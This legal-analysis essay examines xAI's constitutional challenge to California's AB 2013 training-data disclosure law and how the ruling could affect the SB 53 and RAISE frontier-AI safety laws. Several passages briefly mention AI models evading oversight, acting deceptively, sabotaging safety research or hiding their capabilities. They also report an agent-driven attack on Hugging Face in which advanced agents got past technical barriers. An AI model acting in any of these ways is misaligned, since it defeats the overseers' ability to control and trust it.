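In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, now before the Ninth Circuit, Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company has since become SpaceXAI, but the case keeps the old name.

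### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 covers many more companies than SB 53 or RAISE because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, even for free. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies.

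A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list. Most of the topics are matters of record:

- where the data came from, who owns it, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- how many data points there are, which the developer can give as a range, and of what types;
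- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether it includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The other two require some explanation of how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and of whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. Oregon's drug-price law also required companies to report figures and explain their own decisions, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it.

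The law has no penalty clause. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects that the attorney general would enforce it through California's unfair competition law. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, and that OpenAI's is especially general.

xAI posted a limited summary of its own the day after it sued. Its court filing, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), identifies this as a document called the "xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". That title closely matches SB 53's name for a safety framework, so xAI may have used one document to comply with both laws. It has challenged only the training-data law.

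### The compelled-speech claim

xAI argues that a law making a company state particular facts changes the content of its speech. It therefore calls AB 2013 content-based and asks for strict scrutiny. It compares the law to the content-moderation reports in *X Corp.* and to a rule that the Supreme Court struck down in 1988, which made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity.

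xAI also accuses California of discriminating by viewpoint. It objects that the exemptions favor some purposes, such as aviation and defense, over others, such as creative writing. It also cites a legislative analysis that said the disclosures would help "identify and mitigate biases". Because training data shapes a model's answers, xAI reasons, a state that makes developers reveal their data is indirectly trying to change those answers. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak, since exempting a defense system doesn't obviously favor anyone's opinion. He also points out that the statute doesn't ask developers to report on bias.

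Finally, xAI argues that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because customers care about how well a model performs, and only competitors could make much use of facts about its training data. It says that test results are far more useful to customers and that it already publishes them in "model cards".

California could quote this argument in defending SB 53. The law requires large developers' transparency reports to summarize assessments of what a model might do, which is closer to the information xAI says customers want. xAI also faults AB 2013 for not requiring developers to warn the public about a product's dangers. But a developer could reply that useful information is not always commercial speech, and that assessing a danger takes more judgment than listing datasets.

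### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. To qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must try to keep it secret. xAI claims that the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. It says it protects them with confidentiality agreements, security alerts and limits on which employees can see the data and for how long.

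xAI's more aggressive theory is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, equivalent to seizing the property outright. The owner of a secret can exclude everyone else from using it, and publication ends that power completely. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won on this theory with a trade secret. He notes that publication destroys a secret without transferring it to the state, and that California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business there. This second reply is weaker for models released before the law passed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

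As a fallback, xAI argues that AB 2013 is a "regulatory" taking. Under *Penn Central* (1978), a court weighs the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI says it began developing its datasets in early 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and expected trade-secret law to protect them. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was just beginning, so no developer could reasonably assume that lawmakers would never require disclosure.

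Both theories fail if a high-level summary doesn't reveal a secret. In Hattingh's example, a developer that has invented a better way to filter data can say that it filters its data without explaining how. California made a similar argument in the trial court, denying that the law requires developers to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic support the state's argument, because xAI would have to explain why its summary must reveal more than theirs.

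Unlike SB 53 and RAISE, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh thinks SB 53 and RAISE would also be safer from a takings claim because the public has a more immediate interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing what data a chatbot was trained on.

### The vagueness claim

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands, and courts apply this rule more strictly when speech is involved. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", which could mean anything from a single file to the whole public internet. It says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive, so a developer could cover them all and still not know whether it had complied.

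The statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI considers a much larger category. xAI argues that developers, unsure which data the law covers, will disclose more than it requires or drop datasets that California might think biased.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in the Central District of California, refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI won only on standing, which the state had disputed. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had published a limited summary, clearly did not want to disclose more, and could not get the state to rule out enforcing the law against it. A large frontier developer could challenge SB 53 the same way, by publishing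 a sparse document and suing before the attorney general objects.

On free speech, the judge treated AB 2013 as a law that makes companies speak directly to the public, so strict scrutiny applied unless the speech was commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial, because the summaries help people choose between AI models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for instance, a customer might want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

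The judge rejected xAI's claim that California was really targeting bias. The most pointed phrase xAI quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labor federation that supported the bill. He accepted that some customers might avoid a model because of the perceived politics of its data, but thought they were entitled to make that choice.

The judge then had to choose between intermediate scrutiny and *Zauderer* review. He said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the conditions for *Zauderer*, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 has even less to do with advertising than the earlier cases. His order attributes the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, although the company's motion had argued for strict scrutiny.

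That choice hurts states defending the frontier laws. If the most lenient test doesn't apply to a list of datasets, a judge who follows the same reasoning is very unlikely to apply it to a summary of catastrophic risks.

Applying intermediate scrutiny, the judge found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he left open whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. Further evidence might show that the summaries do little to help customers make important decisions, and he noted that customers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. The evidence might also show that California has other interests. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

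Sokhansanj and Arnold highlight this warning. If California had to defend SB 53 under the same test, it would need to justify the amount of detail the law requires as well as transparency in general.

xAI's other claims failed mainly because it had said so little about itself. It had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI may be able to fix this later in the case, since courts can let a company file confidential details under seal.

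On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He thought a list of topics probably gave fair notice even if not exhaustive. He would need more evidence on the difference between training data and development data.

### The appeal

Neither side wants the Ninth Circuit to apply Judge Bernal's test. xAI still argues for strict scrutiny, while California wants the more lenient review that applies to factual commercial disclosures, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The state argues in its brief that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

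On July 22, 2026, two groups supported California in amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a case. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels and argues that *Zauderer* should apply. It also argues that the usual definition of commercial speech is a poor fit for legally required disclosures, because courts first defined the term in cases about voluntary advertising. The brief relies on state interests beyond informed shopping, including privacy and keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which joined the brief, describes the burden as slight in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), because xAI has already complied without apparent harm and can add any context it likes. xAI responds that the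 state may find its limited summary inadequate and demand more.

The comparison with ingredients would help defend only some of the duties in SB 53 and RAISE. A model's release date could easily go on a label, but a developer's assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to compare to an ingredient.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed the other brief. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that compelled disclosure can serve the First Amendment by helping people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The institute asked the court to uphold Judge Bernal's decision on the free-speech claim. It took no position on trade secrets or vagueness in its public summary.

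A three-judge panel heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after the climate ruling. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the Ninth Circuit's decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, but a panel generally has to follow the circuit's earlier published decisions. No ruling had been reported by the end of November.

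If the court follows the climate ruling closely, it could uphold AB 2013 because what data a company trained on is a fact about its own operations. The same opinion could still give developers an argument against SB 53's risk summaries.

### xAI's brief in the Oregon case

About three weeks after Judge Bernal's ruling, xAI urged the Supreme Court to hear the drug industry's challenge to Oregon's price-reporting requirement. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) makes arguments that reach well beyond training data. xAI argues that commercial speech includes only speech that proposes a transaction, and that intermediate scrutiny should apply only to laws that restrict such speech, not to laws that compel a silent company to speak. It would also confine *Zauderer* largely to correcting misleading advertisements.

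The brief warns that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. It suggests that customers would also like to know how Rolex decides who can buy its most coveted watches and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. This objection was stronger in March than it is now, because the climate ruling has since shown that the Ninth Circuit will reject disclosure requirements too far removed from a company's own operations and transactions.

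The brief argues that a company should be free to withhold, among other things, what "internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws". The risk summaries required by SB 53 and RAISE would disclose very similar information. A footnote concedes that *Zauderer* might cover health and safety warnings because governments have required them for so long. A state could try to defend the risk summaries as safety warnings, but it would have trouble showing that governments have long required warnings about AI catastrophes.

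xAI also attacks the Ninth Circuit's rejection of the drug companies' takings claim, which relied partly on how heavily the government regulates their industry. AI developers faced much less regulation in 2023, so xAI has a better argument than a drug company that it expected secrecy. That argument will weaken for future models, because a company that trains one after AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect can hardly be surprised that states require disclosure.

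### Forecasts for SB 53 and RAISE

Commentators mostly agree that a broad win for xAI would endanger the frontier laws. Sokhansanj wrote in January that the company's free-speech theory, if accepted, would call into question SB 53, RAISE and many financial, environmental and safety disclosures. He also thought the claims faced significant hurdles and seemed aimed at appeals courts or the Supreme Court. Simpson (2026) warned in *xAI v. Bonta* that the case could invalidate or "defang" transparency laws across the country. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) wrote in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that an xAI victory would give companies a "roadmap" for attacking SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

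Some of these warnings come from people campaigning for California's side, including Rashkovich, a lawyer on the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief. But Rashkovich told Transformer that the courts would probably favor the state, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

Since those predictions were made in July, the climate ruling and the November argument have made a broad win for xAI in the Ninth Circuit less likely. The panel would have trouble adopting xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech without contradicting the Oregon decision, so a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court poses the greater danger to the frontier laws.

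### What each outcome would mean

The panel could affirm narrowly by holding that xAI has not yet shown it is likely to win. AB 2013 would stay in force, and the case would return to Judge Bernal for evidence about whether the summaries help customers. This would change little for SB 53 and RAISE. Developers could still argue for strict scrutiny in a new case, but they would have reason not to seek an injunction without specific evidence of harm.

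A ruling that settles which legal test applies would have a larger effect. If the panel applied *Zauderer*, California would have a strong defense for requiring the basic facts in transparency reports. Its defense of the risk summaries would be weaker, because a developer could still argue that they are opinions or concern a controversial subject. If the panel instead endorsed intermediate scrutiny, states would need evidence to support each duty. The reasons for treating the speech as commercial would also become important, because reasoning based on customers comparing products would not cover the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

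The effect of a reversal would depend on its grounds. A finding that AB 2013 takes trade secrets would have little effect on laws that allow redaction, and a vagueness ruling would probably depend on AB 2013's wording. The panel could also find that the law requires too much disclosure, perhaps because it covers old models that few people still use. SB 53 and RAISE apply to far fewer companies, so states could distinguish them from AB 2013. Developers would still cite the ruling against any unnecessary detail in those laws.

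A reversal that applied strict scrutiny to factual disclosures about a company's own products would be far more serious. xAI has challenged AB 2013 on free-speech grounds only as it applies to xAI, so an injunction on that claim might at first protect only xAI. But the court's reasoning would bind any federal trial judge in California who heard a challenge to SB 53, and even the basic transparency report would be vulnerable. RAISE would be safer unless the Supreme Court adopted the same rule.

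## Publishing and following a safety framework

Both laws center on a safety framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website, implement and comply with. Publishing the framework is speech, but following it is mostly conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less. Both laws also restrict speech, in addition to compelling it, by banning false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the framework. A court could therefore strike down one of these duties and uphold another.

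### What a framework must contain

SB 53 defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten.

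The table sorts the topics by what a developer's answer would mainly contain. The statutes don't make this distinction, and several could fit more than one label.

| Required topic | Main content of the answer |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices | Existing practice |
| Setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Forward-looking judgment |
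| Applying safeguards based on those assessments | Commitment |
| Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | Commitment |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Existing practice |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | Commitment |
| Securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft | Existing practice |
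| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Commitment |
| Setting up internal governance to make sure these processes happen | Existing practice |
| Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | Forward-looking judgment |

A state can most easily defend requiring a company to describe its existing practices, because the company can do so from its own records. Requiring thresholds is much harder to defend. To set one for biological weapons, a developer has to decide what a model would need to be able to do before mass death became a material risk, and informed people could disagree about that. Commitments are promises, not facts or predictions. The closest precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which California lost its defense of a law requiring online businesses to plan how to reduce risks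 to children.

The duty to comply also turns descriptions of existing practice into commitments. Suppose a developer accurately writes in its framework that it keeps unreleased model weights on machines with no internet connection. If it connects one of those machines six months later without changing the framework, it has arguably broken the law.

New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably describe its approach to them in a sentence, but might struggle to describe in detail how it handles them. A challenger could also attack the extra words under intermediate scrutiny.

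Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification resembles the explanation that Oregon requires when a drug company raises a price, because in both cases a company must explain a past decision. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's requirement.

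The 30 days appear to run from the change itself. If so, a developer could weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and tell the public several weeks later. This flexibility helps a state argue that the burden on developers is light, but makes it harder to show that the duty protects anyone.

### The challenger's case against the publishing duty

A challenger would start by pointing out that the state chose the subjects a framework must cover. A company might think the main dangers of AI are fraud, job losses or surveillance, but it must still publish protocols about mass casualties and billion-dollar disasters. Even a company that thinks such disasters are fantasy must have protocols for managing them, because the statute defines a framework as a set of those protocols. A document that only explained why the company considered the risk negligible might not be "compliant",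 and the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

"Catastrophic risk" is also just one of several ways to define the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's original bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in causing it. SB 53 has neither limit, and New York dropped both when it copied California's definition. A challenger could argue that, because lawmakers changed their own definition within a year, what companies must report is not an uncontroversial fact.

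California's legislative record would help this argument. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote just before the bill passed, describes some of the risks as less established than others. It says these risks, which include loss of human control over AI, are still "the subject of ongoing scientific inquiry and debate". Judges who treat scientific disagreement as controversy could cite this analysis to rule out *Zauderer* review.

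A challenger's strongest precedents involve laws with a similar structure. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the Ninth Circuit objected to the children's online safety law because it made businesses both "opine on and mitigate" a risk. SB 53 also requires both. SB 261, the climate-risk law that failed in November 2026, required companies to report both their climate risk and their measures for reducing it.

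California would answer that the children's law was about other people's speech. That answer is good for cyberattacks and stolen weights but weaker for weapons. A model gives expert help with a biological weapon by producing text, so a safeguard usually means preventing it from producing certain text. A developer could argue that the state is pressing it to censor its own product. The state would point out that the definition excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form, and that nobody has a strong free-speech interest in providing instructions for mass murder.

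### The state's case for it

California's best argument is that the law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves almost everything else to developers. The committee analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer can choose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and it doesn't have to say that a catastrophe is likely or that its model is dangerous.

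If a judge reads the statute as requiring a company to say only "whether and how" it takes each precaution, a company could comply by saying that it doesn't use outside evaluators. The duty would then resemble the disclosure of existing policies that the panel in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. The text doesn't clearly support that reading, because a framework must contain protocols to "mitigate" risk. But judges often prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem, so California's lawyers would have good reason to propose this one.

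SB 53 also leaves out the more intrusive measures in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent others from misusing their models, and that SB 53 imposes no such downstream liability. A state could defend the framework duty as the modest alternative. But as the climate ruling showed, a court applying strict scrutiny may think a direct rule about conduct restricts speech less than the framework duty does.

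As evidence that the danger is real, the committee analysis cites an MIT exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise involved much older models and does not show whether a published framework would have changed the result. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, partly because of how OpenAI, a covered developer, described it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it showed that advanced agents can get past technical barriers when safeguards are inadequate, the Los Angeles Times reports. Although the attack killed nobody, a developer would now have more trouble persuading a judge that catastrophic risk is merely California's opinion.

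The state would also need to connect frameworks to a transaction. A business choosing a model for its own network might want to know how the developer tests for dangerous hacking capabilities, and investors might want to know whether the developer has a plan for an accident. But a framework covers a company's frontier models generally and doesn't accompany any particular sale, so it is harder to classify as commercial speech than a report published when a model goes on the market.

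The ten topics appear in separately numbered paragraphs, so a court could block the one on capability thresholds and leave the one on securing model weights in force. The paragraph on safeguards would be harder to keep in force because it refers to assessments made under the thresholds. The descriptive topics seem likely to survive if the court accepts that they are commercial speech. The thresholds and the assessment of internal use are at real risk of strict scrutiny.

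### Whether earlier voluntary publication weakens the claim

Both legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice", which suggests that the burden is small. They also found that "not all developers" were providing consistent and sufficient information, which is why voluntary publication was not enough.

A company can bring a compelled-speech claim even if it agrees with the message, because the injury is losing the choice of whether to speak. When the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory flag salute in 1943, it didn't matter that many students would have saluted willingly. A company with a voluntary framework can omit a topic, change the framework without explanation or withdraw it. Under SB 53, doing any of these could bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

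Earlier publication matters more to standing. A developer that plans to keep publishing a full framework regardless would struggle to show that the law threatens it. It would need to identify something it wants to leave out, such as its thresholds for biological risk, or object to having to justify changes to the framework.

The frameworks that companies published before the laws required them help the state under intermediate scrutiny and *Zauderer* review, because both tests consider how much a law burdens speech. They also weaken the complaint that the state invented this way of discussing risk, since leading companies were already writing about thresholds and safeguards. A newcomer that never published a framework could fairly argue that its competitors' choices don't bind it.

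The old documents did not necessarily match the new ones, however. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) advised that companies might have to update existing safety protocols to be as specific as the law requires, and that large developers would need to combine their policies in one framework. The firm also warned that misleading statements could now lead to civil liability. Latham & Watkins expected developers to have to weigh the new disclosures against the risk of revealing trade secrets. A developer could cite such advice to show that the law changed more than the legislature's finding suggests.

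Under strict scrutiny, developers' earlier publication of frameworks mostly hurts California's case. The state's best reply is its finding that some developers were not disclosing enough. It would need to support that finding with examples of missing or inadequate frameworks, which the statute doesn't provide.

The companies' political positions may protect the duty for longer than legal doctrine does. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. The committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and says that TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. It adds that some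 groups may not have had time to update their positions after late changes to the bill. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so some of these groups might lack a member with standing to sue.

### A worked example from OpenAI's framework

A dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how the different obligations can apply to the same few words. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

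OpenAI denied breaking the law. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not shown that the model had this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

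The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

The reported passage contains all three kinds of content in the table above. The "high" category is a judgment about what a model might enable someone to do, the safeguards are a commitment, and the tests for autonomy are a practice that OpenAI can describe from its records.

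OpenAI would have only a moderately strong constitutional objection to publishing the passage. California required it to describe its thresholds, but OpenAI chose the categories, decided what makes a model "high" and wrote the rule about safeguards.

Whether OpenAI complied depends on what the passage means. A court might borrow the contract rule that ambiguous words are interpreted against the party that wrote them, which would favor the state. It might instead apply the rule that people should have clear notice before the government penalizes them, which would favor OpenAI. The notice rule is less persuasive than usual because OpenAI could have written a clearer sentence.

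A court might also consider whether the explanation in the safety report materially changed the framework or only clarified what it already meant. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days only if the change was material.

The false-statement ban would apply to OpenAI's claim that it was "confident in our compliance". The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but the duty to comply has no such exception. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its own framework, it could avoid a penalty for saying it had complied and still be penalized for failing to comply.

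### Free speech as a defense to breaking a framework

If California's attorney general sued a developer over a broken commitment, the case would be civil and would probably begin in state court. A constitutional defense alone doesn't let a company move a case to federal court, and federal judges usually decline to interrupt a state's enforcement suit. Which court hears the case could matter a great deal, because California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal questions. They could treat the climate and drug-price rulings as persuasive or decide differently.

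The developer would argue that the state can't punish it for breaking a commitment the state forced it to make. California would answer that it was penalizing conduct, not speech. If a company promises in its framework to conduct a safety review before each release and then skips one, the violation is the missing review, regardless of what the company said about it.

*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) supports the state's answer. Newspapers revealed a source's name after their reporters had promised him confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing over the broken promise, partly because the newspapers had taken on the obligation themselves. A developer would reply that the newspapers chose to make their promise, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework.

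The strength of this defense should depend on the commitment. California requires a developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any. A developer that promises to have outsiders test every model makes that promise voluntarily, so its position is close to the newspapers'. The defense would also be weak for a promise the company published before SB 53 took effect. It would be stronger if the company wrote a statement only because the statute required it and said so at the time.

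A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise in its framework can also amend it and explain why. In a criticism of OpenAI, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", being honest about it and changing it as needed. The duty to comply burdens speech so little because developers can choose and change their own plans.

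The company might still argue that enforcement chills speech. After one large penalty, lawyers would probably replace "will" with "may" throughout a framework, and the public would learn less. That prediction seems realistic and could help a challenger argue that the law works against its own purpose, but it is a weak defense for a company that has already broken a definite promise. The company could also argue that the attorney general sued in retaliation for its public views, but it would need evidence of the official's motives.

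Striking down the duty to publish a safety framework would also affect the duty to follow it. A court could leave the duty to follow in force for developers that chose to keep a framework, since the penalty applies to a developer that fails to follow "its own" framework. But a developer could then avoid the duty by withdrawing its framework.

### The ban on false or misleading statements

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, and this part of the ban on false statements is hard to challenge. Records usually show whether a company ran the tests it promised, and the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising. A developer that falsely told business customers that outsiders had tested a model would have almost no chance of winning on free-speech grounds.

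The ban on such statements about catastrophic risk and its management covers more than advertisements and required documents, so it could apply to an interview, a blog post or testimony to legislators. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. SB 53 and RAISE are narrower than that law because they require the statement to be material, but they don't require the state to prove that anyone relied on it or suffered harm.

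If a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe are absurd and that her company's models could never cause one, her statement would be partly a claim about a product and partly an opinion on a public controversy. An attorney general's lawsuit over it would probably face strict scrutiny, and should probably fail unless the company had test results that contradicted her.

The good-faith exception reduces this danger without removing it. According to the committee analysis, it was among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so the law can still reach a sincere statement that a court considers unreasonable. The First Amendment sets a higher bar in libel cases brought by public figures, who must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded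 the truth. A developer could ask for similar protection when it joins a public debate.

The publishing duty also opens the ban on misleading statements to objection. A company can normally avoid liability for such statements by saying nothing, but a large frontier developer has to describe how it judges uncertain dangers and may have to defend that description later. The objection is stronger for required topics that call for more prediction.

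A challenge to the whole ban would probably fail because the ban has so many valid applications. A company would have a stronger case if it challenged only the ban's application to one of its statements, and experts really disagreed about whether that statement was true.

### Enforcement in 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had appeared in news coverage by the end of November 2026. The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No later report shows that the office acted on the complaint, and no court has decided which reading of the framework was right.

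The state has been more active over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. It names two new chatbot laws that the office is ready to enforce, but does not name SB 53. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

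The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No court has confirmed this, and the claim may be too broad. A developer must report only incidents that meet the statutory definition, but it can violate its own framework even if no one is hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised controls on internal testing that the company didn't apply, the state could have a claim even if the attack was not a reportable incident.

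California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). That accusation overlaps with SB 53's ban on false statements, whether or not the complaint cites the ban. The state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices already covers many misleading claims about products. So even if a developer persuaded a court to strike down SB 53's ban, it could still have to defend the same statements under the older law.

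## Transparency reports at a model's release

A transparency report describes one model at its release, while a safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. Large developers must add summaries of catastrophic risk to the report, but the rest is descriptive and is probably the public disclosure least exposed to constitutional challenge in either law.

### What the report must contain

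In SB 53, the California Legislature listed seven items. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) has the same seven:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to communicate with the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text, images or audio;
- its intended uses;
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

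Neither list includes the kinds of input a model accepts, so a developer doesn't have to say whether its model accepts photographs. The statutes require the risk summaries only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as part of every frontier developer's report.

New York's June 2025 bill did not require a public transparency report; the 2026 rewrite added that duty. In California, lawmakers gave companies below the revenue threshold a lighter reporting duty as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

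The report is due by the time a developer "deploys" a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer doesn't have to report on a model while it uses it only in-house or shares it with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. Neither law requires reports on models released before it took effect, whereas AB 2013, the training-data law, covers releases as far back as 2022.

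A vagueness challenge to "substantially modified", which the statutes don't define, looks weak. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it would be challenging a standard it set itself. A smaller developer doesn't get to set the standard, but it faces no penalty under these laws for misapplying it.

California requires developers to disclose the seven items and only encourages them to disclose more. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the state agency overseeing SB 53 has no broad power to make rules. New York omits the encouragement but authorizes its new office to consider additional publication requirements. If the office added an item that required predictions, a developer could challenge that rule without challenging the original seven.

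### Why most items resemble a product label

The table gives the best objection to each item and an estimate of its litigation exposure.

| Item | Best objection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Website | None of substance, since the report appears on that website | Very low |
| Way to communicate | The developer must maintain a channel for messages it may not want | Very low |
| Release date | Customers may have little use for it | Very low |
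| Languages | "Supported" can be a matter of degree | Low |
| Kinds of output | None of substance | Very low |
| Intended uses | A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses | Low to moderate |
| Restrictions and conditions | The developer must restate its own terms in a document the state requires | Low |

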